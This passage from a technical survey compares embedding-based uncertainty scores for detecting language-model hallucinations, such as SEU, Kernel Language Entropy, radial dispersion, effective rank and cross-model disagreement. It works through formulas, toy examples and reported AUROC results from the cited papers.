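Many of the scores depend on the eigenvalues of such a matrix. An eigenvector is a set of weights on the answers that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvalues here are $2+2s$, $2-2s$, 0 and 0. The eigenvector for $2+2s$ has equal weights on all four answers, so this eigenvalue measures what they share. The eigenvector for $2-2s$ has positive weights on one pair and negative weights on the other, so this eigenvalue measures the difference between the pairs. The other two eigenvalues are zero because the answers within each pair do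 not differ.

| Score | $s = 0$ | $s = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| SEU | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| Degree score | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Eigenvalue score | 2 | 1.11 |
| Exponential of the spectral entropy | 2 | 1.38 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 1.75 |

The last three scores can be read as counts of distinct meanings. All three equal two when the pairs are unrelated, but they disagree when the similarity between the pairs is 0.8. The correct count is two if one pair gives the year 1889 and the other 1887, but one if the first pair is "1889" and the second is "It was finished in 1889". The similarity matrix could be the same in both cases, so no formula applied to it can distinguish them. An encoder's failures with numbers and negation therefore affect every score computed from its embeddings.

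### Averages and distance from the centroid

SEU is also a measure of distance. Let $u_1, \dots, u_N$ be embeddings of length 1 and let $\bar{u}$ be their mean, or centroid. The squared distances from the centroid add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|u_i - \bar{u}\|^2 = N - N\|\bar{u}\|^2$$

The squared length of the centroid is the average of all $N^2$ entries in the similarity matrix. The $N$ entries on the diagonal are 1, and the others have an average of $\bar{c}$, the average cosine between different answers. This gives

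$$\|\bar{u}\|^2 = \frac{1 + (N-1)\,\bar{c}}{N}$$

Substituting this into the first equation and dividing by $N-1$ gives

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|u_i - \bar{u}\|^2 = 1 - \bar{c} = \mathrm{SEU}$$

The left side is the trace of the sample covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of the embedding coordinates. SEU is therefore the total variance of the embeddings. Because the distances are squared, an answer twice as far from the centroid contributes four times as much.

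Two other measures are close relatives of this average. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, treat each answer as a node in a graph and use the similarity $w_{ij}$ between two answers as the weight of the link between them. The degree of an answer is the sum of its weights, including the link to itself:

$$D_{ii} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}$$

The degree score for a question is one minus the average of $D_{ii}/N$. With cosine similarities, it equals SEU multiplied by $(N-1)/N$, so it ranks questions in the same order as SEU does. Lin and colleagues used three other similarities. The first was the share of words that two answers have in common, which ignores word order and often misses negation. The other two were an entailment model's probability that one answer follows from the other, and one minus its probability that they contradict each other. They averaged each similarity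 over both directions.

Directional concentration replaces the average with a statistical model. Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, fit a von Mises–Fisher distribution to the embeddings. This distribution resembles a normal distribution, but it describes directions, and its density is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\, \mu^\top u)$. The vector $\mu$ is the mean direction, and $\kappa$ is larger when the embeddings are closer to it. The uncertainty score is $1/\kappa$. The best-fitting $\kappa$ solves

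$$A_d(\kappa) = \|\bar{u}\|$$

where $A_d$ is a ratio of Bessel functions that increases with $\kappa$. In the worked example, the centroid has a length of 0.71 at $s=0$ and 0.95 at $s=0.8$. In 1,024 dimensions, these lengths correspond to a $\kappa$ of about 1,450 and 9,700.

The equation depends only on the length of the centroid, which SEU determines. With a fixed encoder and number of samples, $1/\kappa$ therefore ranks questions exactly as SEU does and has the same AUROC. The experiments by Chattopadhyay and colleagues are in effect another test of SEU. They used Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B with 300 questions from each of TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open. The average AUROC of $1/\kappa$ was 0.664, compared with 0.688 for semantic entropy, which did better in six of nine settings. The AUROCs for individual settings had margins of error of 0.06 to 0.11, so most of the differences within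 settings could be noise.

Grewal and colleagues reported more favourable results for SEU, but they used different encoders, prompts and models. They also set a stricter standard for correct answers than Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who required a ROUGE-L score of only 0.1. An answer can reach that score even if it has little in common with the reference.

The embedding measure did better on 150 science questions with images. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.67 ± 0.08, compared with 0.51 ± 0.08 for semantic entropy. For Gemma 3, the figures were 0.56 and 0.52. But the same CLIP encoder computed the uncertainty and matched each written answer to a multiple-choice option, so an encoder error could affect both the uncertainty score and the correctness label.

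### Scores for one answer

Lin and colleagues found that confidence in a particular answer predicted whether it was right more reliably than uncertainty about the question did. One such confidence score is the answer's degree divided by $N$. In the earlier example, nine answers name Sydney as Australia's capital and one names Canberra, with a cosine of 0.2 between the two, so "Sydney" has a confidence of 0.92 and "Canberra" 0.28. A user can see from the scores that the answers disagree, but the wrong answer scores higher because it is more common.

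Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, also weight the other answers by probability. To score an answer $y_*$, they compare it with $M$ different reference answers $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{SD}(y_* \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y_i \mid x)\, K(y_*, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y_i \mid x)}$$

The formula adapts kernel density estimation, which estimates how much probability lies near a point by giving nearby samples more weight. The kernel $K$ is 1 for equivalent answers, one half for unrelated answers and 0 for contradictory ones. Qiu and Miikkulainen compute it from an entailment model, as the probability of entailment plus half the probability of a neutral relation. They normalise the answer probabilities by length and generate the reference answers with diverse beam search, which favours answers that are probable and different from each other.

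In the Eiffel Tower example, suppose the reference answers 1889, 1887 and 1891 have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the entailment model classifies different years as contradictory with probability 1, 1889 has a semantic density of 0.6 and 1887 has 0.2. If it wrongly classifies them as unrelated with probability 1, the densities rise to 0.8 and 0.6.

The theory behind semantic density assumes embeddings with cosines of 1, 0 and −1 for equivalent, unrelated and contradictory answers. With an actual encoder, the kernel would become $(1 + \cos)/2$. If two different years had a cosine of 0.9, their densities would be almost the same, at 0.98 for the common year and 0.96 for the rare one. The entailment model is therefore an important part of the method.

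### Radial dispersion

SEU squares the distances from the centroid. Radial dispersion, proposed by Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, adds them up without squaring:

$$\mathrm{RDS}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|u_i - \bar{u}\|_1$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute differences across coordinates, rather than the straight-line distance. A second version weights each answer by its length-normalised probability in both the sum and the centroid.

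This sum depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. Suppose the two pairs in the worked example have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The centroid is (0.5, 0.5), each answer is a distance of 1 from it, and RDS is 4. Rotating both embeddings by 45 degrees leaves all the cosines unchanged but lowers RDS to 2.83. Two encoders could thus give identical similarities but different scores. With straight-line distances, the score is 2.83 before and after the rotation.

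Nguyen and colleagues argue that variance stops being informative when answers form opposing clusters. If unit-length embeddings cancel out, their centroid lies at the origin and their average squared distance from it is 1, however the clusters are arranged. Using the unsquared straight-line distance doesn't help, because that is also 1 for every embedding. The sum of absolute coordinate differences can still vary, but only with how each embedding lies relative to the axes. Such cancellation should be rare, because it requires an average pairwise cosine of $-1/(N-1)$, or −0.11 for ten answers. The encoders in Cao's study mostly gave clearly positive cosines even to very dissimilar sentences.

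Nguyen and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters on SciQ, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), simple arithmetic problems and SVAMP. They drew ten answers per question and used the small encoder MiniLM.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Radial dispersion, weighted by probability | 0.797 |
| Radial dispersion | 0.789 |
| Radial dispersion with straight-line distances | 0.782 |
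| Average squared distance, which ranks questions as SEU does | 0.776 |
| Degree score | 0.766 |
| Semantic density | 0.763 |
| Self-consistency | 0.756 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.697 |

Unweighted radial dispersion outperformed the simple average by a mean of 0.013. It was ahead in 14 of 16 settings, tied in one and behind in one. However, about a quarter of the total gain came from Llama-3.1-8B on the arithmetic problems, and the results have no margins of error. The paper also reports two different values for the simple average with the same model and ten answers, 0.656 and 0.662 on GPQA and 0.934 and 0.942 on SVAMP. These discrepancies are about half the size of the mean gain.

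Radial dispersion's advantage over the simple average also depended on the number of answers. With five answers from Falcon3-7B, the simple average was slightly ahead on GPQA (0.604 against 0.602) and SVAMP (0.877 against 0.866). With 20 answers, radial dispersion was ahead by 0.032 on GPQA and tied on SVAMP. Switching to a larger encoder lowered the AUROC on GPQA by 0.014 to 0.021, a drop similar to or larger than the gain from changing the formula.

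Semantic density may have been at a disadvantage in this test. Qiu and Miikkulainen designed it for answers from diverse beam search, but all the sampling methods in the test used the same random samples.

### Counting meanings with eigenvalues

An average similarity doesn't show whether the answers form separate groups. The eigenvalue score of Lin and colleagues is meant to count such groups without requiring a sharp boundary between them. It first divides each similarity by the square roots of the two answers' degrees, giving $\tilde{W} = D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$. The normalised graph Laplacian is $L = I - \tilde{W}$, and if its eigenvalues are $\lambda_k$, the score is

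$$U_{\mathrm{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

Each $1 - \lambda_k$ is an eigenvalue of $\tilde{W}$, so the score is the sum of the positive eigenvalues. In the worked example these are 1 and $(1-s)/(1+s)$, which sum to $2/(1+s)$. At $s = 0.8$, the second pair adds only 0.11 of a meaning. If the similarities are all 0 or 1 and divide the answers into consistent groups, the score equals the number of groups.

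#### Kernel Language Entropy

Semantic entropy also depends on how many answers each group contains, but not on how similar the groups are. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, address this with an entropy over eigenvalues. A kernel here is a similarity matrix with no negative eigenvalues, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ then also add up to 1, and they have an entropy like any set of probabilities:

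$$\mathrm{KLE}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

Physicists call this the von Neumann entropy. The simplest kernel is $S/N$. In the worked example, its nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5 at $s=0$, which give an entropy of 0.693 nats, and 0.9 and 0.1 at $s=0.8$, which give 0.325 nats. The exponentials of these entropies are the 2 and 1.38 in the table. If every similarity is 0 or 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers, and the result is discrete semantic entropy.

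Nikitin and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two models whose answers fall into three groups of equal probability. One model's groups are unrelated, while the other's include "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace", two mathematicians. Semantic entropy is the same for both models, but Kernel Language Entropy (KLE) is lower for the second. The lower score makes sense if either mathematician would be an acceptable answer. If only one is correct, their similarity does not make the model any more likely to give the right one.

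In practice, Nikitin and colleagues do not use $S/N$. They build a graph from the entailment model's predictions, compute the ordinary Laplacian $L = D - W$ and obtain a heat kernel from it:

$$K_t = e^{-tL}$$

If heat starts at one answer and flows along the links for a time $t$, the kernel's entries give the amount that reaches each of the other answers. When $t$ is short, even identical answers remain partly separate. With the similarities of the worked example as weights and $t=0.3$, the exponential of the entropy is 3.83 at $s=0$ and 3.52 at $s=0.8$, although there are only two distinct answers. At $t=3$, the values fall to 2.03 and 1.00, because a long time merges any answers that have a substantial link.

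Nikitin and colleagues choose $t$ either on validation data or from plots of how the entropy falls as one adds links to a graph. They avoid values at which the entropy collapses too early. They also offer a version that works on groups of answers and a Matérn kernel, which has an extra parameter. For $N$ answers, the eigenvalue calculation needs on the order of $N^3$ operations, but with ten answers this is negligible compared with generating them.

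They report better results than earlier methods across 60 combinations of model and dataset, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. But Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, later found that the heat kernel had a lower average AUROC than semantic entropy across 30 settings (0.766 against 0.792). These tests kept the kernel's own settings fixed, so they don't show how well a tuned kernel could perform.

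#### A kernel from embeddings

EGKE keeps the heat kernel at $t=0.3$ but replaces the entailment model with a sentence encoder. The program removes capitals and punctuation, puts the question before each answer and computes the embeddings $e_i$ with BGE. It then sets the weight of each link to

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|e_i - e_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For embeddings of length 1, this equals $\exp(-(1-\cos)/\sigma^2)$. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines which answers count as similar. At the chosen value of 0.1, a cosine of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.37, while 0.95 gives only 0.007, so the graph mostly links near-duplicates. Adding the question to every answer raises the cosines because the texts then share that part, which may explain why such a narrow bandwidth works best.

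Sankalpana and colleagues used six models with about seven billion parameters and 400 questions from each of five datasets. The table averages their results over the models.

| Dataset | EGKE | KLE with heat kernel | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| SQuAD | 0.747 | 0.674 | 0.736 |
| Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.739 | 0.752 |
| SVAMP | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.827 |
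| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.860 | 0.817 | 0.862 |
| All five | 0.793 | 0.766 | 0.792 |

On average, EGKE was clearly better than KLE with the heat kernel, but it beat semantic entropy by only 0.001, while the reported standard deviations in individual settings were 0.02 to 0.04. EGKE did worst relative to the other methods on SVAMP, where the answers are numbers. This fits the evidence that encoders represent numbers poorly.

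The tie with semantic entropy also depends on the bandwidth. Sankalpana and colleagues tried seven values on the datasets they used for the final comparison. At $\sigma = 0.2$ the average AUROC fell to 0.769, well below that of semantic entropy. The best value, 0.1, was the smallest they tried, so a smaller value might do better. They did not compare EGKE with a plain average of the cosines. Their results therefore support replacing the entailment model with an encoder, but not replacing SEU with a graph and an entropy.

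#### Effective rank

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, apply a similar calculation to a language model's hidden states. They put the vectors from several answers side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how far the vectors extend in different directions. The effective rank is the exponential of an entropy:

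$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

For vectors of length 1, the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. Taking square roots gives more weight to small differences. At $s=0.8$, it reduces the 9:1 ratio between the eigenvalues 3.6 and 0.4 to a 3:1 ratio between the singular values. This alone is why the effective rank is 1.75 and the exponential of the spectral entropy is 1.38. Hidden states also differ in length, which affects the effective rank but not cosine similarity.

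The choice of formula can reverse how two questions rank by uncertainty. Suppose the model answers one question with nine identical answers and one unrelated answer, and answers another with ten answers that have a cosine similarity of 0.8 between every pair.

| Score | Nine identical, one unrelated | Every pair at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SEU | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Eigenvalue score | 2.00 | 1.22 |
| Exponential of the spectral entropy | 1.38 | 2.38 |
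| Effective rank | 1.75 | 7.12 |

SEU gives the two questions the same score. The eigenvalue score ranks the first as more uncertain, and the two entropy-based scores rank the second higher. The eigenvalue ranking is better if the ten answers to the second question are rewordings of a single fact, while the entropy-based ranking is better if they give ten different dates. A formula's advantage in a test may therefore depend on how the encoder spaces answers in that dataset, and may not carry over to another encoder or kind of question.

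### Nearest neighbours

Longer answers cause a different problem for grouping. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that answers averaged 4.1 words for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.9 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 2.3 for Llama2-7B. With Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, the rank correlation between answer length and the number of groups was 0.83. If ten answers all fall into separate groups, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether the answers are nearly equivalent or unrelated.

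Their semantic nearest neighbor entropy (SNNE) does without groups:

$$\mathrm{SNNE}(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(\frac{f(y_i, y_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

The function $f$ measures similarity and can be cosine similarity, an entailment score or ROUGE-L. The inner sum gives most weight to the answers most similar to $y_i$, so a single odd answer affects the result less than it would in an average. The constant $\tau$ controls the strength of this weighting. At $\tau = 1$, an answer with a similarity of 0.8 contributes 82% as much as an exact copy, but at $\tau = 0.1$ it contributes only 14%. In the worked example with $\tau=1$, the score is −2.01 at $s=0$ and −2.29 at $s=0.8$. The scores can be negative because only their order matters.

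The sum includes each answer's similarity to itself, which is the highest possible. When $\tau$ is very small, each answer's nearest neighbour is therefore itself, and the score depends only on the number of exact copies.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that SNNE becomes discrete semantic entropy if $f$ is a suitable constant within groups and minus infinity between them. Nikitin and colleagues prove a similar result for their kernels. Both proofs show that the new measure can reproduce semantic entropy and can also distinguish cases to which semantic entropy gives the same score. Neither proof shows that a particular similarity function will separate right answers from wrong ones.

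With Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, SNNE's AUROC was about 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's. Changing the sampling temperature had an effect of similar size. With ten answers, SNNE's AUROC was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.79 at 1 and 0.72 at 2. Nguyen and colleagues also report that SNNE outperformed the other methods, including the degree score, on average across five question-answering datasets. In that comparison, KLE with the heat kernel did worse than discrete semantic entropy, as it did in the EGKE experiments. A tuned version of KLE that also uses the model's probabilities did better.

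Average word overlap between answers was the second-best text-only measure for summaries and translations, although it did poorly on question answering. Averaging is therefore not always a method's weak point, and the similarity measure can matter more.

### Determinants and hidden states

A determinant multiplies the eigenvalues of a matrix, whereas a trace adds them up. The difference is important for EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024 to measure the spread of a language model's hidden states. Wang and colleagues describe it as based on the determinant of the covariance matrix, while Nguyen, Gupta and Le define it as the trace. Chen and colleagues recommended adding a small regularisation constant of 0.001, which fits the determinant, because a trace doesn't need one. Apart from a constant factor, the determinant form is

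$$\ln \det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \sum_i \ln(\lambda_i + \alpha)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues and $\alpha$ is the constant. The justification is that the entropy of a normal distribution equals half the logarithm of this determinant plus a term that depends only on the number of dimensions.

Without $\alpha$, the score would be useless for a small sample. Ten vectors vary around their mean in at most nine directions, so with 384 dimensions, at least 375 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are zero. The determinant is therefore zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity for every question. Using the ten-by-ten similarity matrix instead removes the unused dimensions, but its determinant is also zero if two answers are identical.

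Regularisation makes the score finite, but the value of $\alpha$ can then determine the ranking. The next table applies the formula to the similarity matrix of four answers in two pairs. In the last row, the answers within a pair differ slightly in wording and have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

| Cosine within pairs | Cosine between pairs | SEU | Log-determinant, $\alpha = 0.001$ | Log-determinant, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
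|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | −12.43 | −3.12 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.133 | −13.45 | −3.99 |
| 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.140 | −7.42 | −3.67 |

With the smaller constant, slight rewording raises the score by 6.0, while making the two pairs completely unrelated raises it by only 1.0. This happens because rewording raises two eigenvalues from zero to 0.02, and the step from 0.001 to 0.021 is large on a logarithmic scale. The larger constant restores the expected order. These values of $\alpha$ do not transfer directly to hidden states, which have a different scale from unit-length embeddings, but scores computed from hidden states are also sensitive to $\alpha$.

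Wang and colleagues compared the determinant form with effective rank on four question-answering datasets. They used the hidden state of each answer's last token in the model's middle layer.

| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.747 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.775 |

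Effective rank had a higher AUROC than EigenScore in 11 of 12 settings, but the average gain was only 0.002 to 0.006, reported without margins of error. The comparison did not include the average cosine similarity between hidden states, so we don't know whether either formula improves on that simpler measure.

Over the 12 settings in which Nguyen, Gupta and Le could compute EigenScore, its average AUROC was 0.636, compared with 0.782 for the average squared distance between sentence embeddings. This gap is far larger than the differences between formulas. It could come from EigenScore's use of hidden states instead of a sentence encoder, or from implementation details.

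Chen and colleagues also tried to make confident errors easier to detect by clipping extreme values inside the network while it generates answers. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman note that this requires tuning another threshold. Clipping also changes the model's computation, unlike the formulas that summarise existing answers.

### Enclosing volume

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, measure the space that the answers enclose. They embed the answers, reduce the number of dimensions, and use archetypal analysis to find $K$ extreme points, called archetypes. Each archetype is a weighted average of the answers, and the method chooses the archetypes so that weighted averages of them reproduce the answers as closely as possible. The score is the logarithm of the volume the archetypes enclose, divided by the number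 of dimensions of the shape they form.

For $K$ archetypes $z_1, \dots, z_K$ that form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or its equivalent in more dimensions), let $m = K-1$ and let the matrix $E$ contain the edges $z_k - z_1$. The volume is

$$V = \frac{1}{m!}\sqrt{\det(E^\top E)}$$

The entropy of a distribution inside a region is at most the logarithm of the region's volume, and only a uniform distribution reaches that limit. The score is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the embeddings if the archetypes enclose the distribution. But the bound ignores how often the model gives each answer. With two archetypes, nine answers of "Sydney" and one of "Canberra" have the same volume as five of each. If the two embeddings are at right angles, SEU is 0.20 in the first case and 0.56 in the second.

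The volume also has the same weakness as other determinants. With two archetypes, the worked example gives a line of length 1.41 at $s=0$ and 0.63 at $s=0.8$. With three archetypes, the volume is zero for every $s$ because two distinct answers cannot enclose an area. Phillips and colleagues add a constant such as $10^{-12}$ before taking the logarithm, so the score is −13.8 at both values of $s$.

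They argue that their bound is tighter than that of Semantic Volume, an earlier measure that uses the determinant of the matrix of inner products of the embeddings. This determinant corresponds to a parallelepiped, whose volume is $m!$ times that of the simplex with the same edges. When the number of archetypes is fixed, this factor shifts the logarithm by a constant and does not change the ranking, so any difference in AUROC must come from the choice of points and edges.

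Phillips and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on five benchmarks. Four contain factual, scientific or medical questions, and the fifth tests whether a method can detect ambiguous prompts.

| Score | Average AUROC over 20 settings |
|---|---|
| Enclosing volume | 0.690 |
| P(True) | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.661 |
| Semantic Volume | 0.638 |

The enclosing volume had the highest AUROC in 11 of 20 settings. Much of its average lead over semantic entropy came from science questions and ambiguous prompts. On TriviaQA, the two averaged 0.777 and 0.780. The standard deviations were usually below 0.02, but they reflect resampling across three runs of each experiment and probably understate how much the results would vary with different questions. The test did not include SEU or another average of cosines, so it cannot show whether archetypes and volumes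 improve on the simplest use of the same embeddings.

The same framework can also choose between answers by outputting the one with the lowest suspicion score. This score combines three signs that an answer is unusual: it has no close neighbours, it is far from the centroid, or it depends on an archetype that few other answers use. Phillips and colleagues tested this only on questions whose sampled answers included both right and wrong ones. On average over 16 settings, it lowered the error rate by 9.2 percentage points compared with the model's default answer, while choosing the answer with the highest degree lowered it by 8.8 points. The standard deviations in individual settings were mostly between 1 and 4 points, so the additional geometry gave no clear improvement over the degree.

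Neither method reduced errors for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. When this model's default answer was wrong, few of its other answers were right.

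## Disagreement in meaning between different language models

A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer looks certain by any measure of spread in its own samples, but other models may answer differently. Researchers can build an ensemble from publicly downloadable language models without training anything. These models come from separate pretraining runs, unlike LoRA adapters on one base model, and they also differ in training data and post-training.

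Models from different developers usually divide text into tokens differently, which makes their token probabilities hard to compare. Embeddings avoid this problem because one sentence encoder can process every model's finished answers. The comparison therefore also works with commercial services that return only text.

### Self-similarity and cross-similarity

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, by Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, separates a model's own variation from its disagreement with other models. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be answers from the model under test and $q^{(i)}_1, \dots, q^{(i)}_n$ answers from the $i$-th of $m$ comparison models. With $s$ for the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the self-dissimilarity and the cross-model dissimilarity are

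$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad U_{\text{cross}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k,j} s\big(r_k, q^{(i)}_j\big)$$

The epistemic term is the difference between them:

$$U_{\text{epistemic}} = U_{\text{cross}} - U_{\text{self}}$$

The self-dissimilarity is the degree score of Lin and colleagues, and serves as the aleatoric term. The table gives three invented cases.

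| Case | Self-similarity | Cross-similarity | Self-dissimilarity | Cross-model dissimilarity | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models repeat one answer | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| The tested model repeats an answer that the others do not give | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| All models guess | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

If the repeated answer in the second row is wrong, it is a confident error. The model's own samples give an uncertainty of only 0.05, while the comparison with other models gives 0.60.

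Hamidieh and colleagues define total uncertainty as the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic terms. The self-similarity cancels in this sum, so the total equals the cross-model dissimilarity. This total is 0.60 in both the second and third rows, so only the separate terms show whether the model is confident. In the main experiments, the comparison set includes the tested model itself, so one fifth of the total comes from its own answers.

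The epistemic term can be zero even when the models disagree. Suppose the tested model answers 1889 half the time and 1887 half the time, while all the others always answer 1889. If $s$ is 1 for the same year and 0 for different years, the self-similarity and the cross-similarity are both 0.5, so the epistemic term is zero. If the tested model instead answers 1889 in 60% of samples and 1887 in the rest, the term is negative, at 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions, corrects this by adding the other models' self-similarity minus the cross-similarity. In the first example, this adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the epistemic term.

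Differences in style also count as disagreement. In the invented similarity matrix for the Eiffel Tower, "1889" had a cosine of 0.80 with "It was finished in 1889" and 0.90 with "1887". If the tested model always answers "1889", the epistemic term is 0.20 when the comparison model gives the right year in a full sentence, but only 0.10 when it answers with the wrong year, "1887". A style difference that is the same for every question would not affect the ranking of questions, but models may vary their style with the question.

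### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. To keep the number of answers equal, they computed self-dissimilarity from ten answers by one model and the total from two answers by each of the five models. A larger Llama model graded the answers against reference answers. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models.

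| Task | Self-dissimilarity | Epistemic term alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| WMT16 (German to English translation) | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |
| NQ-open (Google searches) | 0.676 | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
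| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

The WMT16 row averages the paper's results for individual models because the paper's published averages for that task, all below 0.4, contradict those results. The total was better than self-dissimilarity on every task, with reported gains of 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on WMT16. The epistemic term alone was within 0.05 of chance on six tasks, so it is mainly useful for correcting a model's own spread. Hamidieh and colleagues also tried weighting the two terms unequally, but this raised average AUROC by at most 0.025 on any task.

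The gains on CoQA and WMT16 are much less certain than the gain on HotpotQA. The evaluation used only the first 100 questions from each task, and each model got just three to nine wrong on CoQA and on WMT16, compared with 29 to 42 on HotpotQA. Qwen's AUROC on CoQA rose from 0.466 to 0.595, but Qwen got only three questions wrong on that task.

Sampling more answers from the tested model did not make up for leaving out the other models. On TriviaQA, self-dissimilarity had an average AUROC of 0.74 with five answers and 0.77 with 20, while the total reached 0.89 with one answer from each of five models. This fits the idea that a model repeats its confident errors however many times it is sampled. The size of the advantage is unclear because the total's average AUROC with two answers from each model is 0.87 in this experiment but 0.82 in the main results, which use the same models and dataset.

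The method also helped with two commercial models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The total had an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.59 for self-dissimilarity. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 0.58 and 0.53, so even the total only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones.

The benefit for selective prediction depended on how many answers the system withheld. When it answered 90% of the questions, using the total instead of self-dissimilarity lowered accuracy on four of the ten tasks, by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. The largest drop amounts to about three answers across the five models. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 2.0 points. When the system answered 80%, accuracy rose on eight tasks and fell on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Averaged over all thresholds, the total gave a lower error rate on every task.

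On one graphics processor, generating ten answers took 244 seconds with one model and 392 seconds with an ensemble of five models that gave two answers each. The ensemble took longer because the processor had to load each model in turn. With five processors, the ensemble took 78 seconds, but ten answers from one model could also be generated in parallel.

### One right answer or many

Cross-model disagreement is a good sign of error when right answers are similar and wrong answers vary. Models that know when the Eiffel Tower was completed all give 1889, while those that don't may guess different years. But when asked to name a Jane Austen novel, as in the earlier example, five models might each repeat a different title. Every answer would be right, yet the self-similarity could be 0.95 and the cross-similarity 0.40, the same as for the confident error in the first table.

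Hamidieh and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the tasks with two statistics. If $S_a$ is the set of questions that model $a$ answers correctly, the redundancy of two models is

$$J = \frac{|S_a \cap S_b|}{|S_a \cup S_b|}$$

and the redundancy of a larger set is the average over pairs. Complementarity is the share of questions that at least one model gets right minus the accuracy of the best model. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If 50 of those questions are the same, the redundancy is 50/70 = 0.71 and the complementarity is 10 percentage points. If only 20 are the same, the redundancy is 0.20 and the complementarity is 40 points.

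Across the tasks, the AUROC of the epistemic term correlated at +0.72 with redundancy and −0.72 with complementarity. The term worked better where the models succeeded on the same questions. When models succeed on different questions, one model's correct answer often differs from the others' wrong answers, which raises that model's uncertainty.

Redundancy also depends on accuracy. Two models with accuracy $a$ and independent errors have an expected redundancy of about $a/(2-a)$, which is 0.33 at 50% accuracy and 0.90 at 95%. CoQA and WMT16 had the highest accuracy and some of the highest AUROCs for the epistemic term, so the correlation may partly reflect how easy the tasks were. The correlation is weak evidence for the explanation because there were so few tasks, and so few errors on those two.

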